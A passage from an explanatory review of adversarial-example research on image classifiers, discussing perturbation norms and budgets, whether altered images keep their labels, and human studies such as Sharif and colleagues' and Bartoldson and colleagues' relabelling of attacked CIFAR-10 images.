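Both results come from one dataset and one defence, and the defence had never seen such backgrounds in training. To measure progress on content-preserving changes more generally, Gilmer and colleagues suggested collecting many families of them, keeping some out of training, and testing the model on those. Someone would still have to decide which families preserve the content, since there is no known formula for this.

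### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper with four others but disagreed with part of it in a subsection of his own. His co-authors treat a higher error rate on the test set as a sign of lower security, and argue that a model with mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against several models.

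His example is the fast attack from his 2014 paper, which computes a single altered image from each source image. A finite set of source images therefore gives a finite set of altered images, which has no volume. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify each of these images, and any attacker who knows the method can compute them directly.

He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often they will face an attack. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs is adversarial. Let $c_0$ and $a_0$ be the undefended model's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial inputs, and $c_1$ and $a_1$ the defended model's. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

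$$(1-q)\,c_1 + q\,a_1 > (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,a_0$$

which, if the defence costs some ordinary accuracy and gains some accuracy under attack, rearranges to

$$q > \frac{c_0 - c_1}{(c_0 - c_1) + (a_1 - a_0)}$$

For one ImageNet defence, the threshold was 7.1%. If a stronger attack later lowers $a_1$, the threshold rises. The calculation also weighs all errors equally, which is rarely right for a security system.

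This seems the better way to think about the trade-off, but it doesn't make the security argument for small perturbations convincing. $q$ has to be the share of inputs from attackers who follow the benchmark's rules, and Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers would.

Goodfellow's other dissent is a footnote defending basic research. He writes that work on small perturbations is useful if it reveals something fundamental about how deep networks succeed or fail, and that it may have consequences for security later. His co-authors don't really dispute this. They think errors are worth removing however they were found, and they ask researchers to give that as their reason instead of an implausible attacker. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks*, a forum post about the paper, suggests the topic is popular for a more mundane reason, which is that one short equation defines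 the problem and researchers can work on it without knowing anything about road signs or malware.

Invisibility is not especially important for this kind of basic research. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow wrote that the exercise "shouldn't be primarily about human perception".

### How often do people notice?

For stealth, the budget should be small enough that people miss the change, but if only labels matter, it should be as large as possible without changing the image's correct label. The usual budget of 8/255 can't be the best choice for both, and there is some evidence that it's too large for stealth.

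*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) mainly proposes a training method, but it also reports a survey of 330 people recruited online. The survey used photographs of birds, 224 by 224 pixels. Participants first saw an unaltered photograph and one altered by up to 8/255 per value, then a second pair with a change of only 1/255, to show how hard the task could be. They then judged 50 images one by one as altered or not. These were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and altered by up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

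Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They detected most of the altered images at 4/255, and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful, and that robustness to smaller changes matters more where a human operator is watching.

The set-up made detection easier than usual. Participants knew they were looking for alterations, had seen examples, and saw five versions of the same photograph, four of them altered. They also weren't asked what kind of bird they saw. Somebody can notice grain all over a picture of a cardinal and still see a cardinal, so the 80% figure is no evidence that changes of 8/255 alter the label.

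*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower rates when it tested an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images and knew to look for alterations. They flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8 brightness levels and 42% at 16. The pictures, the attack and the mix of images all differed from the bird survey, so it's hard to say which difference accounts for the gap.

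But the attack method affects how visible a change is. In a second test, ten people each looked at 40 images from four attacks and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. All four attacks had a budget of 16, which limits the change to any value. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick exactly half, these percentages only compare the attacks and aren't detection rates. Still, they differ between attacks with the same budget, so the budget doesn't determine how visible a change is.

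Some researchers no longer claim that the change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses perturbation budgets of 8/255 and above and avoids calling the changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also uses 8/255, notes that close inspection reveals the change in a minority of images, and makes "no claim of invisibility". Researchers who don't claim invisibility but score a model against the source image's label need separate evidence that people would still give the changed image that label.

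## How do norms measure closeness, and how large are the usual budgets?

That evidence has to be about a particular norm as well as a particular number. A limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel allows very different images from a limit of 0.3 on the total change, and people may still apply the original label to the images allowed by one limit but not to those allowed by the other.

Write the perturbation $r$ as a list of $d$ changes, $r_1$ to $r_d$, one for each value in the image. Most of the norms in this research come from one formula, which Sharif and colleagues give for a choice of $p$:

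$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Researchers mainly use three versions, called L0, L2 and L∞:

$$\|r\|_0 = \text{the number of } r_i \text{ that are not } 0 \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i^2} \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the size of the largest change, which the general formula approaches as $p$ grows because that change dominates the sum. L0 counts the nonzero changes and is not strictly a norm, since the formula is undefined at $p = 0$ and doubling every change would double a true norm but does not affect the count.

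An L0 budget limits how many values change but not by how much, so an attacker can turn a few pixels from black to white. An L∞ budget allows every value in the image to change, but by no more than $\varepsilon$ each. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) notes that L2 noise can concentrate on the salient parts of a picture, while L∞ noise spreads small adjustments across all of it.

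For example, here are two perturbations of a grey image with nine pixels. The first brightens one pixel by 0.3, darkens another by 0.4 and leaves the other seven unchanged. The second brightens all nine by 0.1.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ | 0.4 |
| All nine pixels, by 0.1 | 9 | $\sqrt{9 \times 0.01} = 0.3$ | 0.1 |

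The first perturbation is smaller in L0 but larger in L2 and L∞, so which of the two is smaller depends on the norm.

### Where the usual numbers came from

The two best-known budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, both in L∞. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used them in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) to train the networks that later became standard targets for new attacks. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but the paper's main text doesn't explain why they chose these values. The MNIST budget is slightly above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, and the rounding argument still works for it.

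*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and has a second CIFAR-10 leaderboard with an L2 budget of 0.5. It takes these thresholds from earlier papers and presents the label-preservation assumption as their aim, describing them as "chosen such that the true label should stay the same" for every ordinary input.

Some papers use budgets that differ from the leaderboard's. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) used 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on a nine-class version of ImageNet. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) used only 0.375/255 to test 42 image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into features for other programs to use.

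| Images | Norm | Budget | In brightness levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.1 | 25.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues; Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | depends on how the attacker spreads it | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 4 | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, nine classes | L∞ | 0.005 | about 1.3 | Yang and colleagues |
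| 42 image encoders | L∞ | 0.375/255 | 0.375 | *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* |

The last budget is less than half a brightness level, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would round every value back to the original. This leaves no doubt about the label, but it also means that an attack within this budget tests the model on almost nothing beyond the source image. The attacks still worked, and for one encoder, measured robustness fell by 27.7 percentage points when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10.

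Researchers can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting robust accuracy across many budgets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommended this, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still argues for it because standard evaluations continue to report a single fixed budget. Carlini and colleagues want the curve to extend until the attack succeeds on every image, even if it does so by turning the input into a real member of another class. This checks the attack, since one that fails with an unlimited budget must contain an error. But at such large budgets, many of the model's "failures" are correct answers, so a reader has to know the budget at which the source labels stop being right to interpret the curve.

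### Converting one norm into another

For any perturbation of $d$ values,

$$\|r\|_\infty \;\le\; \|r\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\;\|r\|_\infty$$

The L2 distance equals the L∞ distance when only one value changes, and it is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large when all $d$ values change by the same amount. An L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows an L2 distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An attacker can always reach this maximum if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or less, because every value between 0 and 1 can then move by $\varepsilon$ in at least one direction.

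| Image | Values ($d$) | L∞ budget | Largest L2 distance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the L∞ leaderboard allows L2 distances more than three times the L2 leaderboard's budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 127 levels, while the L∞ budget allows only 8. Each budget allows images that the other excludes, so a good score in one norm doesn't guarantee a good score in the other.

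The meaning of an L2 budget also depends on the image's size. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph changes each value by 2.3 levels, compared with a third of a level over a 224 × 224 photograph.

On MNIST, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 distance of up to 8.4. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with L2 budgets, and they remarked that at 4.5, just over half that distance, the changes were large enough that even a person could be confused. Carlini and colleagues add that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker limited to 0.3 per pixel still can't turn a typical digit into the neighbouring one, because erasing a stroke means changing its pixels by nearly 1. To use the full 8.4, they have to spread the change over the whole image as a grey haze. So two perturbations with the same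 L2 distance can have quite different effects on the label, depending on where the changes are.

### At 0.5, every image can turn grey

L∞ budgets have a hard ceiling. Every value in an image lies between 0 and 1, so it's never more than 0.5 away from 0.5:

$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn any image into the same uniform grey by setting every value to 0.5. Nobody could tell which digit or animal the image used to show, so the labelling oracle returns ⊥ and the label-preservation assumption fails for every labelled image.

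The grey square also limits any model's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. It lies in the ball around every source image, and the model gives it one label, so only source images with that label can count as robust. On a test set with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%. Carlini and colleagues use this limit as a sanity check. If a model seems to do better than guessing at 0.5, the attack isn't working properly. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that would fail this check because it reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

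The ceiling is lower for images with little contrast. An attacker can turn a picture into a single uniform colour if, in each colour channel, the brightest and darkest values differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$. At 8/255 that is 16 levels, so the usual budget could be enough to erase an aeroplane photographed in thick fog. Most photographs have far more contrast. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can reduce the difference between ink and paper from 1 to 0.4, which leaves the digit pale but readable.

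Labels can also fail well below 0.5 for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues judge that people can often still read MNIST's bold black-and-white digits with noise of 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most of CIFAR-10's small colour photographs completely unrecognisable. These are the researchers' own impressions, and measuring where people stop giving the original label takes experiments with human participants.

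### A tilted photograph is far away in every norm

A change with a large norm can also leave the label intact. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, filling the gaps at the edges with black. People still see the same dog or horse. The researchers tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted an error if the model misclassified any of them. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model fell from 93% to 3%.

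Sharif and colleagues measured how far two of these altered photographs had moved from their originals:

| Norm | Distance after rotation and shift | Largest possible on CIFAR-10 | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | at least 3,010 | 3,072 | – |
| L2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | at least 0.87 | 1 | 8/255 (0.031) |

The L2 distance is more than 30 times its leaderboard budget, and the L∞ distance is nearly 28 times its budget. The result generalizes beyond these two photographs. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the transformed images stayed within the usual norm budgets.

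A norm compares two images position by position. If a white dog stands in front of a dark hedge and the picture moves one pixel to the left, some positions along the dog's outline change from nearly white to nearly black. The L∞ distance is then close to 1, although the dog looks the same.

An L∞ ball large enough to contain those two tilted photographs can't preserve the label throughout. Including a photograph at an L∞ distance of 0.87 requires a budget above 0.5, and a ball that large also includes the grey square.

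Training within the ball doesn't reliably help with tilted images either. Rowe and colleagues used a coarser search of 300 combinations and found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept 25.9% accuracy, while a model trained to resist L∞ changes kept only 18.5%. Against a standard L∞ attack, the trained model had scored 56.6% and the ordinary model zero. When the researchers tilted the images and then used a stronger attack to add L∞ noise within the usual budget, the trained model's accuracy fell to 3.5%.

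Rotations also need a limit, because a 6 turned 180 degrees becomes a 9. Engstrom and colleagues chose 30 degrees to keep the images visually similar, so they too relied on a judgement about what people would see.

### Equal distances, unequal pictures

Engineers who compress and transmit images met a similar problem before adversarial examples became a research topic. They often score a damaged picture by its mean squared error, which is the average of the squared changes:

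$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i^2 = \frac{\|r\|_2^2}{d}$$

If two altered versions of a picture have the same mean squared error, they are the same L2 distance from the original. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, treat the measure as an attempt to give the similarity of two signals a single score.

In a well-known demonstration, researchers made four altered copies of a photograph of Einstein. They stretched the contrast of one, shifted the overall brightness of another, blurred the third, and scattered black and white dots over the fourth, adjusting each change to give the same mean squared error. The copies differ greatly in visual quality.

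Two different kinds of change to an MNIST digit can produce almost the same L2 distance. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 2.8, and switching eight pixels from blank to full ink gives 2.83. The first change leaves the digit intact on a slightly grey background, but the second could draw a short stroke, which might be enough to close a gap in a carelessly written digit. An L2 budget that allows one change allows about as much of the other, so it has to be small enough to keep the more harmful kind from altering the digit.

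### How far apart are the classes?

Yang and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence that the label is safe within some radius. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to its closest neighbour from a different class. A budget $\varepsilon$ passes the overlap test if the smallest of these distances is more than $2\varepsilon$.

| Dataset | Budget used | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
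|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

All four datasets pass, and distances from test images to training images were slightly larger. MNIST would also pass at the more common budget of 0.3, since 0.737 is more than 0.6. The figures for the last two datasets exclude a few bad images. In SVHN, for example, the researchers removed three of 73,257 training images, including one picture that appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

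They then proved that such a gap makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least $2R$ apart, and that the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If $x$ has label $y$ and $x^*$ is less than $R$ from $x$, then $x^*$ is less than $R$ from class $y$. It must be more than $R$ from every other class, because otherwise $x$ would be less than $2R$ from that class. So the classifier gives the label $y$ to every point less than $R$ from $x$.

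Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and that current training methods cause the trade-off. As a demonstration, they trained networks with access to the test images, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.99% accuracy under attack. Without that access, their best CIFAR-10 result was about 52%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) explains how such a gap can arise by constructing problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one is hard to learn.

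None of this shows that people would give the label $y$ to every image in the ball. The proof counts $y$ as correct throughout the ball because the source image has that label, so it concerns source-label error. The measurements don't cover the altered images between the collected ones.

The classes in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart, so a budget of 0.1 passes the overlap test. But the user study that Suggala and colleagues cited suggests that this budget is too large for people's labels to stay the same.

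A large L∞ distance between two images is also weak evidence that they show different things. L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two photographs with 3,072 values each nearly always differ a lot in at least one. The tilted dog is at least 0.87 from its own original, although both show the same dog, while the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes is only 0.212 apart.

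Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, not every possible image, and warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They write that there may well be dogs that look like cats, but such pictures mostly don't appear in these datasets.

### Most possible images lie near a border

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They considered every possible image of a given size, including those that look like static, and every possible way of dividing those images into classes. They called a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all the images. At most one class can be larger than that, and it would consist mainly of static.

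For images with $n \times n$ pixels and $h$ colour channels, they proved that in any interesting class, fewer than a share

$$2e^{-2c^2}$$

of the images keep their class under every possible change to $2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$ values, for any positive $c$. To see what this means for images the size of CIFAR-10's, set the share to 1%, which makes $c$ about 1.63. With $n = 32$ and $h = 3$, the formula gives 92 values. So for more than 99% of the images in the class, changing at most 92 of the 3,072 values, or 3%, is enough to move the image into another class.

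The proof treats each image as a point and connects two points if the images differ in exactly one value. In such a network, any set that isn't too large grows quickly when its neighbours are added. An image is safe from $k$ changes if every image within $k$ steps of it is in the same class. If a class had many safe images, then those images and everything within $k$ steps of them would form a set larger than the class itself, which is impossible because they all belong to it. So few images are safe, and nearly all images in the class lie close to a border.

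A second theorem gives a tighter limit for L2. For ordinary colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, fewer than 1% of the images in an interesting class can withstand every change of L2 size 3.69. Two random images of this size are typically about 22.6 apart. The theorem weakens quickly at smaller distances. At 1.74, the largest L2 size that a change within the L∞ budget of 8/255 can have, it guarantees only that about 15% of the class lies within that distance of a border. At the leaderboard's L2 budget of 0.5, it guarantees nothing. The theorem gives no useful limit for L∞, because the bound approaches 1, the full range of a pixel, as $p$ grows.

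The result applies to people as well. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who sees images on a monitor and gives each one a label or no label, using a record of past answers to stay consistent. If at least half of all possible images look like static and get no label, then the labelled images together form an interesting class, and most of them must be a small change away from having no label. A small change can also give an unlabelled image a label. The researchers drew a parachute in a few thin lines over a photograph and over random static, and it is easy to see in both. A line drawing alters few pixels, so it is small in L0, though it can be large in L2.

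This rules out a universal safe radius. At an L2 distance of 3.69, the label-preservation assumption can't hold for most of the 32 × 32 images that people could label. But "most images" here means most of the possible lists of numbers, with each list counted equally, and photographs are a tiny fraction of these. If each of the 3,072 values in one photograph of a cat either stays the same or moves by one brightness level, there are about $10^{924}$ possible results, all of which look like the same cat. All the photographs ever taken are a negligible fraction of that number, so all or none of them could belong to the 1% of images that the theorem leaves out.

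Both results can therefore hold for the same classifier. The nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues assigns a single label throughout a ball around each photograph in the dataset, while most of the other images in its classes may lie close to a border. To score a model, researchers need the assumption to hold only around their source images, and Croce and colleagues state it that way, limiting their claim to ordinary inputs. Neither the distances between classes nor the theorem can confirm that claim, because neither involved asking people what an altered photograph shows.

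## Do people still give the original label within the usual budgets?

Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people in the United States. Each participant chose the best of ten labels for each of 25 small pictures. Some saw the original pictures and others saw altered ones, so nobody could compare the two. The study measured which labels people chose, not whether they noticed a change.

The researchers ran one study for each norm, with three groups in each. The first group saw unaltered pictures, and the second saw adversarial examples from a standard type of attack. The third saw pictures that were about as far from their sources as the second group's, but that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the model. The models were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. The last three columns give the share of answers that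 matched the original label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Standard attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited 75 images by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible while checking the network's answers. The edits changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, slightly fewer than the standard attack did. People nearly always read a different digit, and by majority vote none of the 75 images kept its original label. People who saw the edited images were almost as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 compared with 4.47 on a five-point scale).

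The researchers altered the photographs with software, using a similarity score called SSIM that tends to follow people's judgements of picture quality. They adjusted the standard attack to keep this score high, and made the misleading pictures by lowering it. People's confidence in the misleading photographs fell to about 3 out of 5, so many of those pictures had probably become unclear, whereas the edited digits had turned into other digits.

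The label-preservation assumption covers every input in the ε-ball, so the last column is enough to refute it at these budgets. But the budgets for photographs are large. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times RobustBench's budget, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that became standard. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that misleading people may be impossible at lower thresholds.

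A program that measures robust accuracy tests a model only on the images that an attack produces, so the "standard attack" column is more relevant to published scores. People mostly gave those images their original label. The L∞ attack still lowered human accuracy by 12 percentage points, even though the researchers had adjusted it to keep the images similar to their sources. An attack without that adjustment might have lowered accuracy further.

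### Brief glances and slight preferences

An attack can influence people without changing the label they would give with unlimited time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from ten ordinary networks and had an L∞ budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. The researchers chose a size large enough for people to notice but, in their own judgement, too small to change the answer of someone with unlimited time.

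Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise at a glance, so as a control, the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. This kept their size and texture but broke their alignment with the picture, and it almost completely removed their effect on two test networks. People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes than for the other two pairs of classes.

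In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people saw a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to make networks answer "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attack's target more than half the time. Loss of picture quality is a weaker explanation here, because blur alone wouldn't favour dogs over cats.

The researchers considered whether they had fooled people or had changed the true class. They concluded that they had fooled people, because viewers with no time limit generally still gave the original label. Their evidence was thin. They invited readers to look at the example pictures, and they asked 13 participants by email what they saw, given more time, in a picture of a spider that people often mistook for a snake at a glance.

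Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people without a time limit. In a cat-or-dog task, people still gave the original label more than 86% of the time. They mislabelled 13.5% of pictures with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers acknowledge that the perturbations may have hidden parts of the picture that people need to tell the classes apart.

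Their main experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and about 390 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Since neither omelette is a cat, people had little other basis for choosing, and even a slight influence from the perturbation could show up in their choices.

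When people saw two versions of a picture, such as an omelette, and chose which looked more like another class, such as a cat, they picked the version that the attack had pushed towards that class 52% of the time at a budget of 2/255. Guessing would give 50%. A neural network that the attack hadn't used made the same choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically significant and grew with the budget. But when people had to name what was in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

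### Robust models produce different perturbations

By 2023, the evidence suggested that people with enough time would nearly always give the original label at a budget of 8/255. But attacks on an ordinary network and on a robust one can produce very different images, even within the same budget.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories, such as dog, bird and crab, to attack four networks with the same architecture. One network had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The study recruited 119 people online, who saw the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of the nine categories.

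Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers at L2 distances up to 30. But when the perturbations came from the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a distance of 30 no longer matched the source image's category.

The attack could also steer people towards a category the researchers chose. At a distance of 30, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. Blending the photographs with real pictures from that category, within the same distance, had almost no effect on their answers.

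The disruption stayed about the same as viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds, though even the longest viewing time was under a second.

The 90% figure, however, comes from changes with an L2 distance of 30, about five times as large as any that the ImageNet leaderboard permits. The leaderboard's L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 6.1 for photographs of this size, and even 8/255 would allow only 12.2. A distance of 30 is still small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising a picture.

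With the most effective network, people started to choose the attack's target category more than 10% of the time at an L2 distance of about 9. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change that large, but a budget of 4/255 does not. The comparison is rough because an L2 attack can concentrate its changes in a few places, which an L∞ budget prevents. Still, the result suggests that people's labels may start to change close to the usual budgets when the attacked model is robust.

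### The CIFAR-10 images that fooled the best model

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined whether people still give the original label at the standard budget. They wanted to find out why CIFAR-10, a small and simple dataset, remained unsolved after a decade of work on robustness. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data.

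Their best network trained on 300 million different synthetic images as well as the original dataset. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test. The formulas predicted that with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

One explanation was that the attack had changed the true labels of the remaining 10%, so even a perfect classifier would fail on them. To test this, the researchers had people label the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that their best network had misclassified.

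Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image, choosing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered originals. The researchers also used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, to label the attacked images. None of the four could answer that an image had no label, so the researchers had to infer this from wrong answers and low confidence.

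An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one human judge gave it with high confidence. Accepting any single correct label would have included lucky guesses. Of the images, 1,902 were valid. The other 727, or about 28%, were invalid, meaning they no longer fitted the label the benchmark scored them against.

The invalid images fell into two groups:

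- **Deceptive images** made up 39% of the total, or about 280. The network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. In the published examples, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that were clearly absent from the original pictures.
- **Ambiguous images** made up the rest. They showed no object clearly, and the judges found them warped or hard to interpret.

These changes happened at 8/255, the budget the leaderboard uses on the assumption that the true label stays the same. This evidence indicates that the assumption is false for at least several hundred test images. The deceptive images are the stronger evidence, because most judges agreed on what they saw in them.

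The validity rule is fairly lenient. If one judge was confident that a picture showed a cat and the other three saw a dog, it still counted as a valid image of a cat. But the rule applied only to the attacked versions, so some images may have failed because the original photograph was already hard to recognise.

### How well would people score?

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how people would score on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images the network had labelled correctly, and added the average number that the human judges got right among the rest. The result was 90.46%, very close to the level at which the formulas predicted networks would stop improving.

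That figure implies that the human judges gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images. GPT-4 gave it to 44%. The researchers point out that the attack targeted the network and not the judges, so the human figure doesn't measure human robustness. An attacker who could optimise images directly against a person might do much better.

The researchers attribute the human errors, roughly 10%, to invalid images, but the attack probably didn't cause all of them. They report that the judges' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. The judges' accuracy on the unaltered versions was therefore between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. At that rate, the judges would have mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of these photographs without any attack, which accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 percentage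 points by which the estimate falls short of 100%.

The close match between human accuracy and the predicted limit for networks also depends on the formula. The researchers fitted two formulas that can predict performance with perfect synthetic data. The one they used for the headline prediction gives a limit of about 90%, while the other gives about 87% when its result is converted to accuracy in the same way. Both support a limit below 100%, but they don't determine it precisely enough for the match with human accuracy to mean much.

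To correct the benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images and recalculated both scores:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the images raises both scores by about 6 points, so the network remains about 17 points behind people. The network's original robust accuracy of 73.71% is more than 26 points below 100%, but the human judges also fell about 9 or 10 points short of 100%.

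Another problem with the corrected test set is that the attack on one particular network made those 727 images invalid. The attack will produce different altered images against a different network, so some of the 727 source images may keep their labels and others may lose them. People would need to check each model's failures to apply the same correction fairly to every model on a leaderboard.

The study also did not check the 7,371 images that the network got "right". If the attack changed an image's true label and the network still gave the old one, the benchmark counted a mistake as a success.

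The three human judges were a small and unrepresentative group, since they belonged to the research team, knew CIFAR-10 well and knew the purpose of the study. The researchers added GPT-4 as a judge to supplement them, but its answers depended on its instructions. In a preliminary test on some of the images, telling it that some pictures might have been attacked improved its accuracy by about 5%. The researchers acknowledge the small number of judges as a limitation and put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could label them.

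These limits make the exact count of 727 uncertain. A larger panel might put it at 500 or 1,000, but it seems unlikely to reject nearly all the deceptive images, because for each one most of the judges independently chose the same wrong class from ten options.

### A house that became a road

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect in a different type of model. Fort had helped develop a defence that combines predictions from many layers of one network and from several resolutions of the image. Another team had reported an attack that reduced the defence's robust accuracy to almost zero, and Fort was trying to reproduce their result.

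The other team acknowledged a mistake in its program that shows why a label can be copied only once, from the source image to an altered one. The program ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and kept each round's change within 8/255, but each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the source image. The total change was nearly 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20, more than enough to turn any picture grey.

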